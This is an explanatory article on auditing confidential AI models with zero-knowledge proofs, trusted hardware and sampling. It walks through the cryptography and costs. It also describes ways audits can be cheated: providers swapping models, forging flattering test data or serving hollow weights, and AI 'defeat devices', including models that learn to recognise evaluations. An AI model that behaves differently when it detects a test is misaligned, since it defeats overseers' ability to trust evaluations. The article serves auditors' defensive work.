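# Trusted hardware and sampling compared with zero-knowledge proofs for auditing confidential AI systems

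## What an audit of a confidential AI system has to establish

In an AI audit, an outside party checks a company's claims about one of its AI systems, for instance that the system makes few errors or treats two groups of people alike. Confidentiality makes this harder because a model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, and a company that hands over the weights has more or less handed over the product. The test data is often private too. Researchers have developed several ways to check claims without the company handing over either. These methods differ a good deal in cost and in what the auditor still has to take on trust.

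A regulator auditing a mortgage lender's own scoring model wants to know whether the scores really come from the model it approved, and whether that model rejects one ethnic group more often than another. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small version of this audit using 409,905 real US mortgage applications from 2022. The bank's model was a logistic regression, a simple formula that weighed income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. The researchers played the bank's part by generating zero-knowledge proofs (ZK proofs), which are cryptographic proofs that a computational statement is true and which reveal nothing else. According to the paper, banks ordinarily send examiners documents instead, and fairly often the model's weights and validation data too. Reviewing this material by hand takes on the order of quarters, and each additional reviewer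 increases the risk of a leak.

Uddin and colleagues mapped their proofs to SR 11-7, a guidance letter that US bank regulators had already replaced in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The mapping is out of date, but the audit problem remains. In the European Union, HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* lists credit scoring among the AI Act's stand-alone high-risk uses, and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) confirms that the rules for those uses apply from 2 December 2027.

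### Who hides what from whom

The lender is the provider, the party that runs the AI system and undergoes the audit. The regulator, or a firm working for it, is the auditor. (In a proof protocol, cryptographers call them the prover and the verifier.) The provider wants to keep its weights and training data from the auditor, and from any competitor the auditor might talk to. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) treats the applicants as a party with their own guarantee. The auditor should learn nothing about the finances an applicant has to show the lender to get a decision.

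The auditor also has to keep its test cases secret, or a lender could tune its model to them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the provider never sees the test data and the auditor never sees the weights. The scheme also separates the auditor from the regulator, who is the only other party to see the auditor's code and data.

A better model may cost more to run, which gives a provider a financial reason to advertise one model and serve another, as South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. Serving a different, smaller or more heavily quantized model than the one claimed is called model substitution. Quantizing a model means rounding its weights to fewer digits, which saves memory and computing time but somewhat reduces quality.

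### Execution claims and property claims

An execution claim is a claim that a given output came from a given model run in a given way, such as "the approved model produced this applicant's score". A property claim is a claim about how a model behaves overall: its error rate, its benchmark score, its fairness gap. For the lender, an obvious property to examine is demographic parity, which Franzese and colleagues define with a tolerance θ:

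$$\left|\Pr(\text{approve}\mid \text{group } a)-\Pr(\text{approve}\mid \text{group } b)\right|\le\theta$$

Suppose the approved model grants loans to 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 nonwhite applicants. The lender could prove all 200 execution claims, and the gap in approval rates would still be 0.15. Conversely, the lender could prove that its approved model has a gap of only 0.01 on a test set, then score real applicants with a different model. The property claim would be true, but it would not protect those applicants.

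A property claim also depends on the data used to test it. Franzese and colleagues describe a data forging attack, in which the provider assembles an easy dataset on which its model looks fair. To counter this, Uddin and colleagues have the examiner issue a random number that determines which rows enter the test. They found that a bank could still cheat by removing unfavorable records from the full pool before the random number arrives. They propose making the bank fix the pool in advance, alongside filings the law already requires, but have not yet implemented this.

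*FairZK* (2025) derives a bound on a model's unfairness from its weights and some aggregate information about the inputs, and the provider proves that bound. Generating the proof took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. Because the method uses no test set, the provider cannot rig one, but someone still has to supply the aggregates honestly. The proof also doesn't establish which model produced a particular person's score.

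### Whether the audited model is the one in use

An audit also has to establish whether the provider runs the tested model for its customers, which an auditor can easily overlook after a successful test. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) call this problem the deployment integrity gap in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*. Their proofs concern a fixed bundle of model files, so a dishonest provider could keep producing valid proofs about that bundle while running something else for its customers.

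The best-known case of a product that behaved differently under test is Volkswagen's diesel vehicles. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles of model years 2009 to 2016 with software that recognised an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the vehicles emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The agency issued its first notice of violation on 18 September 2015.

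*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the idea of a defeat device to AI and divides it into three parts: a detector that recognises the test, a concealed change of behaviour, and the resulting gap between tested and real performance. It opens with an example from April 2025, when Meta submitted a model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by head-to-head comparisons. The model briefly took second place, but the Llama-4 Maverick that Meta released to the public was a different model.

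An auditor would need different checks for the two cases, although Ferrara treats them as one mechanism. Meta's two models were different files, so comparing their digital fingerprints would have revealed the difference. Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so the fingerprints would have matched. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed them with an on-road emissions study. An auditor who fears a built-in test detector therefore has to examine the model on inputs that look like ordinary use, even if the fingerprints match. Ferrara argues that such a detector can also emerge from training without anyone building it on purpose, and cites a 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at distinguishing evaluations from ordinary use, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1.

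### Terms the audit relies on

The fingerprints are hashes, short strings of fixed length that a hash function computes from a file of any length. NIST, the US standards institute, requires that nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to an input, or find two inputs with the same hash. If the lender changes one weight in a billion, the model's hash changes.

A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes data such as model weights without revealing them. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the two properties it needs: it reveals nothing about the data (hiding), and nobody can later show that it matches different data (binding). If a lender publishes a commitment to its model's weights in January, it cannot present a retrained model in June as the original. A hash alone is binding but does not always hide the data.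 Given the hash of a salary, for example, anyone could hash every plausible salary and look for a match, so hash-based commitment schemes combine the data with a secret random number before hashing.

A Merkle tree suits large collections. NIST's *Merkle tree* entry describes it as data hashed and combined until a single root hash represents the whole. If the regulator approves a set of a million test applications, the lender can show that a particular application belongs to the set by supplying about 20 hashes besides the root, because each step up the tree halves the number of hashes. Scaramuzza and colleagues use a Merkle root this way to stop a provider from slipping unapproved inputs into an audit.

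A proof system is sound if a false claim has only a very small, stated probability of being accepted. Uddin and colleagues split their mortgage test into 32 chunks with one proof each. If a false proof is accepted with probability at most $2^{-100}$, the chance of accepting at least one false proof among the 32 is at most $32 \times 2^{-100} = 2^{-95}$, which is negligible. But soundness covers only the exact statement in the proof. Their prototype has no separate commitment to the weights, so a valid proof shows only that some set of weights, tied to the key the examiner holds, produced the fairness figure. The examiner cannot check those weights against a commitment that the bank published elsewhere.

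A false positive occurs when a check flags an honest provider for cheating. A check that wrongly flags one in 1,000 honest answers will raise about ten false alarms over 10,000 such answers, and an auditor who cannot tell those from real cheating has little evidence to take to court.

A threat model is a list of who might cheat and what they can do. In the mortgage example, the bank may swap models or pick flattering data, and the regulator may try to learn the bank's secrets. Whether a test works depends on this list. Plain questions and answers work well against an honest provider but badly against one that recognises the audit and falsifies its answers, which is the kind Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) assume in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. With 400 queries split evenly between two groups, each changed answer moves one group's approval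 rate by 1/200, so the provider can hide an excess disparity of 0.01 by changing two answers. They have in mind a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, run the same searches itself, and deleted what came up.

### Mathematics, a chip maker or a random draw

An auditor who relies on ZK proofs assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer the provider could obtain. Scaramuzza and colleagues note that this shifts trust rather than eliminating it. The auditor does not have to trust the provider to be honest about the claim itself, but still depends on the proof software being correct and, for some proof systems, on an honestly run ceremony to generate the public parameters.

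A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The hardware signs a statement, called a remote attestation, that identifies the software loaded there. To rely on this evidence, the auditor has to trust that the chip maker designed the chip well and kept its signing keys safe. For the prototype that Schnabl and colleagues built, the auditor has to trust Amazon Web Services. They suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware so that each party can choose which attestation to believe, but then a single broken TEE is enough to leak the weights.

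Sampling relies on chance to catch cheating. The auditor checks a random selection of outputs or computations, and either demands a proof for each one (a sampled proof) or re-runs it through a trusted copy of the model (reference replay). The provider must not be able to predict which ones will be selected. Even then, sampling usually misses rare cheating. If each decision has a 1% chance of being checked, and a check always exposes cheating, a lender that cheats on one applicant has a 99% chance of escaping detection, while one that cheats on 500 has a chance of $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. Sampling therefore suits an auditor looking for systematic cheating, but gives an individual applicant little assurance.

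### Yardsticks for comparison

Five measures serve to compare these routes from here on.

- Strength of guarantee: how likely a false claim is to pass, and under what assumptions. The $2^{-95}$ and the 0.7% above are both probabilities. For a TEE there is no comparable figure, because nobody can calculate the odds that someone will find a flaw in a chip.
- Secrecy: what the auditor and the public learn beyond the verdict. By the count of Uddin and colleagues, a pass-or-fail result gives away at most one bit, so ten such results every quarter come to at most 40 bits a year. A provider that publishes its model's individual answers on a benchmark gives away much more, and South and colleagues warn that a rival could train a copycat model on them.
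- Cost to the provider: mainly computation, which is easiest to compare as a multiple of the cost of simply running the model, plus the engineering. It also matters when the work happens. A proof that the provider can finish overnight is less of a burden than one that the applicant has to wait for.
- Cost to the auditor: the time, equipment and expertise needed to check the evidence. Scaramuzza and colleagues verified proofs about small credit and income models in well under a second, whereas reference replay requires the auditor to have a trusted copy of the model and the hardware to run it.
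- Whether the evidence can be rechecked months later: a court or a second auditor may want to verify stored files without the provider's help. Scaramuzza and colleagues count this among the main reasons to pay for full ZK proofs. Even those have a shelf life, since a large enough quantum computer would break the proof system they chose for their credit example. They accept that risk because they expect such a proof to matter for only five to ten years.

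## Zero-knowledge proofs: what they show about a model and what they cost

To prove an execution claim in zero knowledge, a provider must convince the auditor that a particular input, passed through the committed weights, gives a particular output, without revealing the weights or the intermediate results. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) traces most of the work to three building blocks: commitments, a protocol called sumcheck, and table lookups. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains how these fit together for a language model.

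### From weights to equations

The provider first commits to the weights. In the scheme Liang and colleagues use, it arranges each table of weights in rows and compresses each row into a single point on an elliptic curve, mixing in a random number to hide the row. The provider can later open the commitment, which means proving the value of certain weighted sums of the committed numbers without revealing the individual weights. Committing takes a while for a large model, but the provider does it once and reuses the result for every later proof.

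Next, the provider rewrites the network as arithmetic over a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ for some prime $p$, with sums and products that wrap around at $p$. Neural networks use fractions, so the provider multiplies every number by a fixed scale and rounds down. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.7314 becomes 731, and a weight of −0.25 becomes $p-250$, which behaves like −250 in this arithmetic. The result is a circuit, a public list of equations that connect the input, the weights, the intermediate values and the output. The secret values that satisfy the equations form the witness.

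Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum of products of two numbers. The sumcheck protocol lets the auditor verify such a sum without adding it up.

### A sumcheck by hand

Suppose one entry of a matrix product combines four secret weights (3, 1, 4, 2) with four public inputs (2, 5, 1, 4). The provider correctly claims that the result is 6 + 5 + 4 + 8 = 23. Let the prime be 101.

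The provider cuts each list in half and draws straight lines from the entries of the first half to those of the second. For the weights, the lines are $3+X$ and $1+X$: at $X=0$ they give 3 and 1, and at $X=1$ they give 4 and 2. For the inputs, they are $2-X$ and $5-X$. The provider multiplies matching lines, adds the products and sends the auditor the result:

$$g_1(X)=(3+X)(2-X)+(1+X)(5-X)=11+3X-2X^2$$

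The auditor checks that $g_1(0)+g_1(1)=11+12=23$, as claimed. Then it draws a random number, say 7, and works out $g_1(7)=-66$, which is 35 modulo 101. The provider now has to prove the value 35 instead of 23. Putting $X=7$ into the four lines leaves two weights (10, 8) and two inputs (−5, −2), which halves the problem.

The second round works the same way. The lines are now $10-2X$ and $-5+3X$, and the provider sends

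$$g_2(X)=(10-2X)(-5+3X)=-50+40X-6X^2$$

The auditor checks that $g_2(0)+g_2(1)=-50-16=-66$, which is again 35 modulo 101, and draws another random number, say 4. This gives $g_2(4)=14$. One weight value and one input value remain, $10-8=2$ and $-5+12=7$, and their product is 14. The auditor can compute the 7 itself because the inputs are public. To check the 2, it has the provider open the commitment at the point (7, 4), which proves that the committed weights give this value there. In a real zero-knowledge proof, the provider also masks each polynomial with random values so that partial sums such as 11 and 12 do not leak.

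Now suppose the provider falsely claims 24. It must send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 24, such as $11+4X-2X^2$. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so this one matches the true polynomial at a random point with probability at most 2/101. At 7, the false polynomial gives 42 and the true one gives 35, so the provider must now justify 42. The final check fails unless the polynomial it sends in the second round happens to match the true one at the next random point. Over both rounds, the false claim passes with probability at most 4/101, or about 4%.

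That would be useless in an audit, but real systems use far larger primes. Liang and colleagues work in a field of about $2^{255}$ elements, where even their longest sumcheck has an error below $2^{-248}$. Doubling the length of the sum adds one round, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The auditor's work therefore grows slowly, while the provider still has to process every term.

### Lookups and the chain of layers

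Networks also apply functions that are awkward to write as sums and products. A simple one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. For these the proof uses a public table of valid input and output pairs, such as (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). If the network applied ReLU to −1, 2 and 2, the provider has to show that the pairs (−1, 0), (2, 2) and (2, 2) all occur in the table. A random number condenses each pair into a single value, and a second random number $\beta$ goes into this test:

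$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\beta+s_i}=\sum_j \frac{m_j}{\beta+t_j}$$

The left side contains the pairs $s_i$ that the network used. The right side contains the table rows $t_j$, each multiplied by $m_j$, the number of times the network used that row. Here $m_j$ is 1 for (−1, 0), 2 for (2, 2) and 0 for the rest. A false pair such as (−1, 5) would add a fraction to the left side with no matching fraction on the right, and the two sides would almost certainly differ. Both sides are sums, so the provider can prove them with sumcheck. The auditor computes the table itself, because otherwise the provider could use a table for a different function.

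Softmax, the function that turns a language model's attention scores into proportions, requires computing exponentials over a wide range of values. Liang and colleagues split each score into digits, look up each digit in a small table and multiply the results. Even so, softmax took 56 to 64% of the proving time for the models they studied with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

The proof works backwards from the output. Each layer's sumcheck ends with a claim about that layer's weights, which the provider proves by opening its commitment to them, and a claim about the layer's input, which is the output of the layer before. The auditor checks that these claims match exactly from one layer to the next, back to the public input. If a single layer were wrong, the false claim would carry back through the earlier layers until the auditor checked it against the commitment or the input. For the smaller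 models, Liang and colleagues calculate that a false result has a probability of about $2^{-127}$ of passing, assuming nobody can break the elliptic-curve commitment.

In practice, the provider and auditor can both derive the random numbers by hashing the messages so far, instead of the auditor sending them live. This technique, called the Fiat–Shamir transform, lets the provider prepare the whole proof alone as a file that anyone can check later. An interactive protocol produces no such file. Confidential-DPproof, a 2024 interactive protocol that certifies privacy-preserving training, keeps the auditor online for about 100 hours, according to Liang and colleagues.

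### Why proving takes so much longer than running the model

GPUs, the processors that run most large AI models, get much of their speed from units that multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Proof systems based on elliptic curves need numbers about 256 bits wide. To multiply two of these, a processor that handles 32 bits at a time has to split each into eight pieces and multiply every piece of one by every piece of the other. This takes 64 multiplications, and the processor still has to reduce the result modulo a prime. Some newer proof systems use numbers of only 31 to 64 bits.

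The witness is also much larger than the model. When a GPU runs a model, it can discard most of a layer's results once the next layer has used them, but a prover has to account for all of them. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and each head compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with every other. A 2,048-token prompt therefore produces grids with 4.3 billion entries in total. Fine-tuning makes the witness even larger because it adds the gradients. According to Xia and colleagues, one prover allocates 2.9 terabytes of memory over a single fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, about 200 times the size of the weights at 16 bits each. The job fits on one GPU only because the prover handles the layers one at a time.

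The provider has to commit to the witness as well as the weights, so the cryptography has to process both. In a test that Xia and colleagues cite, committing and proving took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor for a single polynomial with 268 million coefficients (about a gigabyte of data).

They also ran six provers and published the measurements in November 2026. No single step dominated the proving time. In zkLLM, a prover for large language models, the slowest step was opening commitments for a 1,024-token prompt (36% of the time) and computing the witness for a 2,048-token prompt (44%). Speeding up one step therefore has a limited effect on the total. One GPU design they reviewed made sumcheck about eight times faster but the complete proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. Their own four changes to zkLLM's code partly cancelled each other out and left the total unchanged at 29 seconds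 per layer.

They also found that, in proofs of fine-tuning, opening the fixed weights of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 11.5 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048. This finding matters more for audits because a provider can spread the fixed time over many test cases by packing them into one proof, while a proof of a single short answer for one customer must include all of it.

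### What full proofs cost, from 2024 to November 2026

The systems in the table below prove that a language model produced an output. Xia and colleagues collected the developers' figures for all of them except FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives the measurements for that system. The A100 and the H100 are two generations of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Prompt lengths, rounding and security levels differ, so only large gaps between rows mean much.

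| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | one A100 | 0.39 s |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | server CPU | about 0.68 s |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | server CPU | 0.34 s |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | server CPU | 0.70 s |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | one H100 | 0.019 s |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | one H100 | 0.009 s in batches of 24 |

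zkLLM was the first of these to reach models with billions of parameters. Its developers needed 803 seconds for one pass over a 2,048-token prompt, and the proof took up less than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT*, by Qu and colleagues, cut the work for a much smaller model by merging equations from the non-linear layers and running more of the proof in parallel, which brought a GPT-2 inference down to 21.8 seconds without a GPU. Both systems prove a single pass through the network. A model makes one pass for every token it writes, so a provider that proved each pass separately would prove most of the same text over and over. DeepProve avoids this by proving a whole generated sequence at once. Its proofs take between 1 and 3.7 seconds to check.

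Xia and colleagues could confirm some of these figures. DeepProve's developers had reported 64 tokens per minute for Gemma 3 on a 24-core server with 512-token inputs, and Xia and colleagues got 57. With zkLLM's public code, proving one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took them 47.8 seconds. At that rate, all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes, nearly twice what the developers had reported for a model almost double the size. Xia and colleagues used a different version of the code and a slower variant of the A100, so this was not an exact replication. Proving the layer took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. They couldn't get DeepProve to prove a 7-billion-parameter model. Even for Gemma 3, with 270 million parameters, it used 260 gigabytes of main memory for a 1,024-token prompt.

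The fastest figures, from the second half of 2026, come from the company Attestable. On 11 August it announced 20 million dollars in funding and said it had solved practical zero-knowledge proofs. The Attestable Audits protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, which relies on trusted hardware, is a separate project. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company reported 53 tokens per second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on a single 16,000-token sequence, and 77 per second on four sequences of 4,000 tokens. The proofs take up 4 to 8 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks them in 0.16 to 0.65 seconds. Attestable also disclosed that it rounds all matrix products to 8-bit integers and supports at most 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what Gemma 4 can handle.

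By 12 August, however, Attestable had not named its proof system. noze found no field size, none of the settings that determine how likely a false proof is to pass, no analysis of soundness, and no software that would let an outsider repeat the benchmark. Attestable says that its proofs offer 100 bits of security, meaning that forging one should take on the order of $2^{100}$ operations, but an auditor can't check that figure. The company also did not publish the memory needed or the total proving time, although 53 tokens per second over 16,000 tokens implies that proving took about five minutes.

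Anthropic introduced FlashProve on 2 November in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) and released the code. FlashProve handles Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. Only about 17 billion of them are used to process any one token, and the prover's work depends on this smaller number. Razzaq reports 111 tokens per second when one H100 proves 24 requests together, and 17 per second for a request on its own. Committing to the model's parameters takes about 39 minutes, and the commitment lasts for about 16 million requests. At the rate Liang and colleagues measured on an A100 with elliptic curves, committing to 400 billion parameters would take 14 to 16 hours. FlashProve uses hash functions instead, which should also withstand a quantum computer, but its proofs are larger (19 megabytes) and take 17 seconds to check. It accepts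 at most 1,024 tokens per request.

FlashProve also makes Attestable's reported speed easier to believe. Tokens per second multiplied by the number of active parameters is 1.6 trillion for Attestable and 1.9 trillion for FlashProve. The two companies therefore report similar performance, and one of them has published its code. This similarity is not evidence that Attestable's proofs are sound.

Proving with FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running Maverick with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. That ratio is well below what Xia and colleagues measured for zkLLM, even though vLLM is faster than the unoptimised code they used as a baseline. A company that uses 100 GPUs to serve customers would still need 7,000 to 9,500 more to prove every answer. The same ratio is manageable for a one-off audit. Ten thousand test cases of 1,024 tokens each would occupy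 one H100 for about 26 hours, compared with about 20 minutes without proofs.

### Proving a score instead of a single answer

Those ten thousand proofs would support a property claim, but the auditor would see every answer. South and colleagues describe a format that reveals less. The provider runs its model on a public test set, proves each result and condenses the proofs into a certificate containing the overall score (such as accuracy or a fairness measure) and a hash of the weights. A customer can then check the score without seeing the weights or repeating the test. Because the test set is public, however, the provider could have trained the model on it, and the certificate would not reveal this.

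*Trustless audits without revealing data or models* (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, which extends the proof to training. The provider commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. It can then answer an auditor's questions about the data or the weights, such as whether the training data included a certain copyrighted work, with a further proof for each answer. Testing the finished model could not settle such a question. But the provider has to prove every training step. Liang and colleagues quote 328 seconds per step for MobileNet v2, an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters, so a short run of 1,000 steps would take almost four days. Checking the proof of a step takes 6 milliseconds.

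Liang and colleagues leave training out and prove only how well the finished model does on data that the auditor picks. Their protocol, zkLLMPoT, depends on the order of events:

1. The auditor chooses an objective, which is a formula that yields a single number, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The provider fixes the circuit and commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and reveals them.
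4. The provider computes the objective on these texts and proves that the committed weights give that value.
5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if the value lies within the range.

The provider learns the test texts only when it can no longer change the model, which solves the problems of memorised test data and of the forged datasets that Franzese and colleagues worry about. However, the auditor can use each set of texts only once, because the provider could then train its next model on them. In the hardware-based scheme of Schnabl and colleagues, the provider never sees the test data, so the auditor could reuse it.

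The standard objective is the loss, which grows as the model assigns lower probabilities to the words that actually come next in a text. Liang and colleagues cite a case in which further training on biomedical papers lowered a model's loss on such texts from 1.32 to 0.99. To verify a claim like this, an auditor could demand a loss below 1.1 on papers it chose itself. For a fairness audit, the objective can be the difference in loss between texts about two groups. An unusually low loss on one document suggests that the model memorised it.

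Liang and colleagues estimate proving times on an A100 of 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, each with 512 tokens of test text (about a page). Checking a proof takes less than half a second, and the proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 megabytes. These times are sums of separate benchmarks for each type of operation, run on made-up numbers of the right dimensions, so a complete proof for a real model could well take longer. Proving a thousand such pages one after another for the 13-billion-parameter model would take about a day and a half.

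The loss is also limited as a measure of behaviour, because it reflects the probability a model assigns to existing text. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice has to look at what it writes, so the provider has to prove the generation of whole answers, as DeepProve and FlashProve do.

### The proof concerns a rounded copy of the model

Providers usually run their models in floating-point arithmetic, but most proofs concern a copy that the provider has converted to whole numbers, and its outputs sometimes differ from the original's. Suppose a model rates two candidates for the next word at 2.304 and 2.301. Multiplying by 100 and rounding turns both into 230, so the copy may choose the lower-rated word. Since each word influences those that follow, the rest of the answer can then be quite different.

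Because the proof covers a rounded copy of the model, even an honest provider can be unable to prove an answer it gave. This happens when the floating-point model it used and the rounded copy give different answers. An auditor who treats a missing proof as evidence of cheating would then wrongly conclude that the provider cheated. The discrepancy is easier to miss when the proof is about a property of the model. A proved fairness gap of 0.01 applies to the rounded copy, and applicants whose scores are close to the cut-off may get different results from the model in actual use.

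The obvious remedy is to serve customers the whole-number model itself, which may reduce quality only slightly. Xia and colleagues report that the output of DeepProve's 12-bit version of small language models stays close to the original. But they say it is still an open problem to find number formats that suit both proofs and everyday use, partly because different chips have to produce exactly the same digits. Until providers adopt such a format, an auditor should ask them to compare the served model directly with the proved one, preferably on the cases closest to a decision threshold.

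### The committed file and the running service

Even a strong proof of a benchmark score doesn't show that the deployed model is the one that was tested. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe this as the deployment integrity gap. South and colleagues suggest that customers request a proof of an individual answer and compare the hash of the weights in that proof with the hash in the certificate. If the hashes match, the tested model produced the answer. This check doesn't cover answers that come without a proof.

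*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes current practice, in which the provider can deliver an answer at once and generate a proof only if somebody asks for one, by repeating the computation. To do this, the provider must have committed to the weights before answering, and it must keep the input and the random seed it used to pick words. Customers and auditors must also use the same published commitment. Otherwise a provider could show the auditor one commitment and its customers another.

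The rest of the service can also differ from what the auditor tested. Many chatbots add hidden instructions to what the customer types. A proof refers to one exact input, so the provider has to disclose these instructions or build a more complex proof that keeps them secret but fixed. The proof does not cover a filter that rewrites the model's answers unless the provider includes the filter in the circuit.

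The software has to check what the protocol requires. When Xia and colleagues tested their version of zkLLM's public code, it rejected truncated inputs and corrupted intermediate values. But it did not tie the values of the weights to the claim, so a proof still passed after they changed the weights. They describe this as a limitation of the code. An auditor relying on that program could have accepted a proof about the wrong model, so a useful test is to change a few weights and see whether the verifier rejects the proof.

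### A valid proof does not show that a large model did the work

The provider usually publishes the model's architecture, including the number and size of its layers, and keeps the weights secret. The proof establishes that some set of committed weights with this architecture gives the stated output. Gong and colleagues show that a provider can exploit this by choosing weights that fill the declared architecture but make most of it redundant, so that a much smaller model gives exactly the same answers. The provider can then serve customers with the small model, at the small model's running costs, and still produce a valid proof for the large one whenever an auditor asks.

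The proof system works as intended here, because every equation holds. A verifier therefore cannot tell such a hollow model from a genuine one by examining proofs. Response times don't help much either, since the provider can add a delay. Gong and colleagues say that testing the model's behaviour, or comparing it with a reference model, might expose a provider that exaggerates too much, but they did not evaluate either method.

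The result matters to an auditor when size is part of the claim, because a valid proof is no evidence for such a claim. For example, a provider may charge more for a model because it supposedly has 400 billion parameters, and Gong and colleagues point out that some rules for allocating computing resources also depend on declared size. But if a lender proves that its committed model has a fairness gap below 0.01, the gap is below 0.01 for those weights even if the model is hollow.

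A public reference hash rules out hollow weights if someone other than the provider can examine the weights it was computed from. Gong and colleagues therefore exclude models with public weights from their attack. If a provider says that it serves Llama 4 Maverick, the auditor can download Meta's weights, round them by the same published rule and compute the commitment itself. (If the commitment contains random numbers to hide the weights, the provider has to hand those over, which does it no harm when the weights are public.) A match proves that the provider committed to Maverick, and the binding property prevents it from using hollow weights in any later proof.

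If the model is secret, someone the auditor trusts has to inspect the weights once and record their hash, either in person or with a program running in trusted hardware. A hash that only the provider has vouched for proves only that the weights haven't changed since the provider committed to them, so sham weights would pass the check if they were the ones committed.

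## How a trusted execution environment produces audit evidence

A program that inspects secret weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) can give an auditor a hash and a verdict, but the auditor never watches it run, so the TEE also provides evidence of which software it loaded. The processor encrypts the program's memory, hashes the software it loads, and signs that hash with a key that only the chip holds. The auditor traces the signature back to the chip maker before sending in its test data.

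### From encrypted memory to a signed report

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how this works on AMD's server processors. SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. Normally the hypervisor, the program a cloud operator uses to run these machines, can read all their memory. Under SEV-SNP, a small security processor on the same chip generates a random key for each virtual machine, and the memory controller uses it to encrypt the machine's data before it leaves the chip for main memory. The hypervisor never gets the key. It could still try to replace a new encrypted block with an old one, so the hardware also checks who owns each block and detects the swap. The operator can still switch the machine off.

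While the virtual machine loads, the security processor computes a running hash over its memory, one block (or page) at a time:

$$L_i = H\big(L_{i-1}\,\|\,H(\text{page}_i)\,\|\,\text{address}_i\,\|\,\text{type}_i\,\|\,\text{permissions}_i\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function SHA-384, and $\|$ means joining data end to end. The last value is the launch measurement. Because each step includes the result of the one before, changing a single byte or loading the same pages in a different order gives a different measurement. In a typical set-up, the measurement covers the firmware, the core of the operating system, the initial files and the start-up settings. It does not cover anything the machine loads later.

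The software usually loads the model weights and test data after it has been measured, so it has to hash them itself. It can give the security processor 64 bytes of its choice, such as a hash, to include in the signed report. An auditor who relies on that hash is therefore trusting the software as well as the chip. The signature is still valid if a bug makes the program hash one file and run another.

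The chip derives its signing key from secrets that AMD fuses into it during manufacture and from the version numbers of its firmware. A firmware update therefore changes the key, which is meant to prevent a chip with old, vulnerable firmware from signing with the key of an updated one. However, researchers have extracted the underlying secret from one generation of these chips. AMD certifies the chip's key with an intermediate key, which it certifies with its root key.

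### Checking the report and releasing the secrets

An auditor who wants to send confidential test cases to such a machine proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It sends the TEE a fresh random number, which the TEE includes in its report. This rules out a replay of an old report.
2. It obtains the certificates for the chip's key and checks the signatures up to AMD's root key. It should keep its own copy of the root key, since an attacker on the network could supply a fake one.
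3. It checks that AMD has not revoked the certificate and that the firmware is recent enough.
4. It compares the launch measurement with the value it expects and checks that debugging is off.
5. It encrypts the test cases so that only this TEE can decrypt them.

The TEE generates a pair of keys when it starts and includes the public key, or its hash, in its attestation report. The private key never leaves the protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes an alternative in which a key management service holds the decryption key and releases it only to a TEE whose attestation satisfies a preset policy. This suits a provider that keeps its encrypted weights in cloud storage, but the provider then depends on the service to apply the policy.

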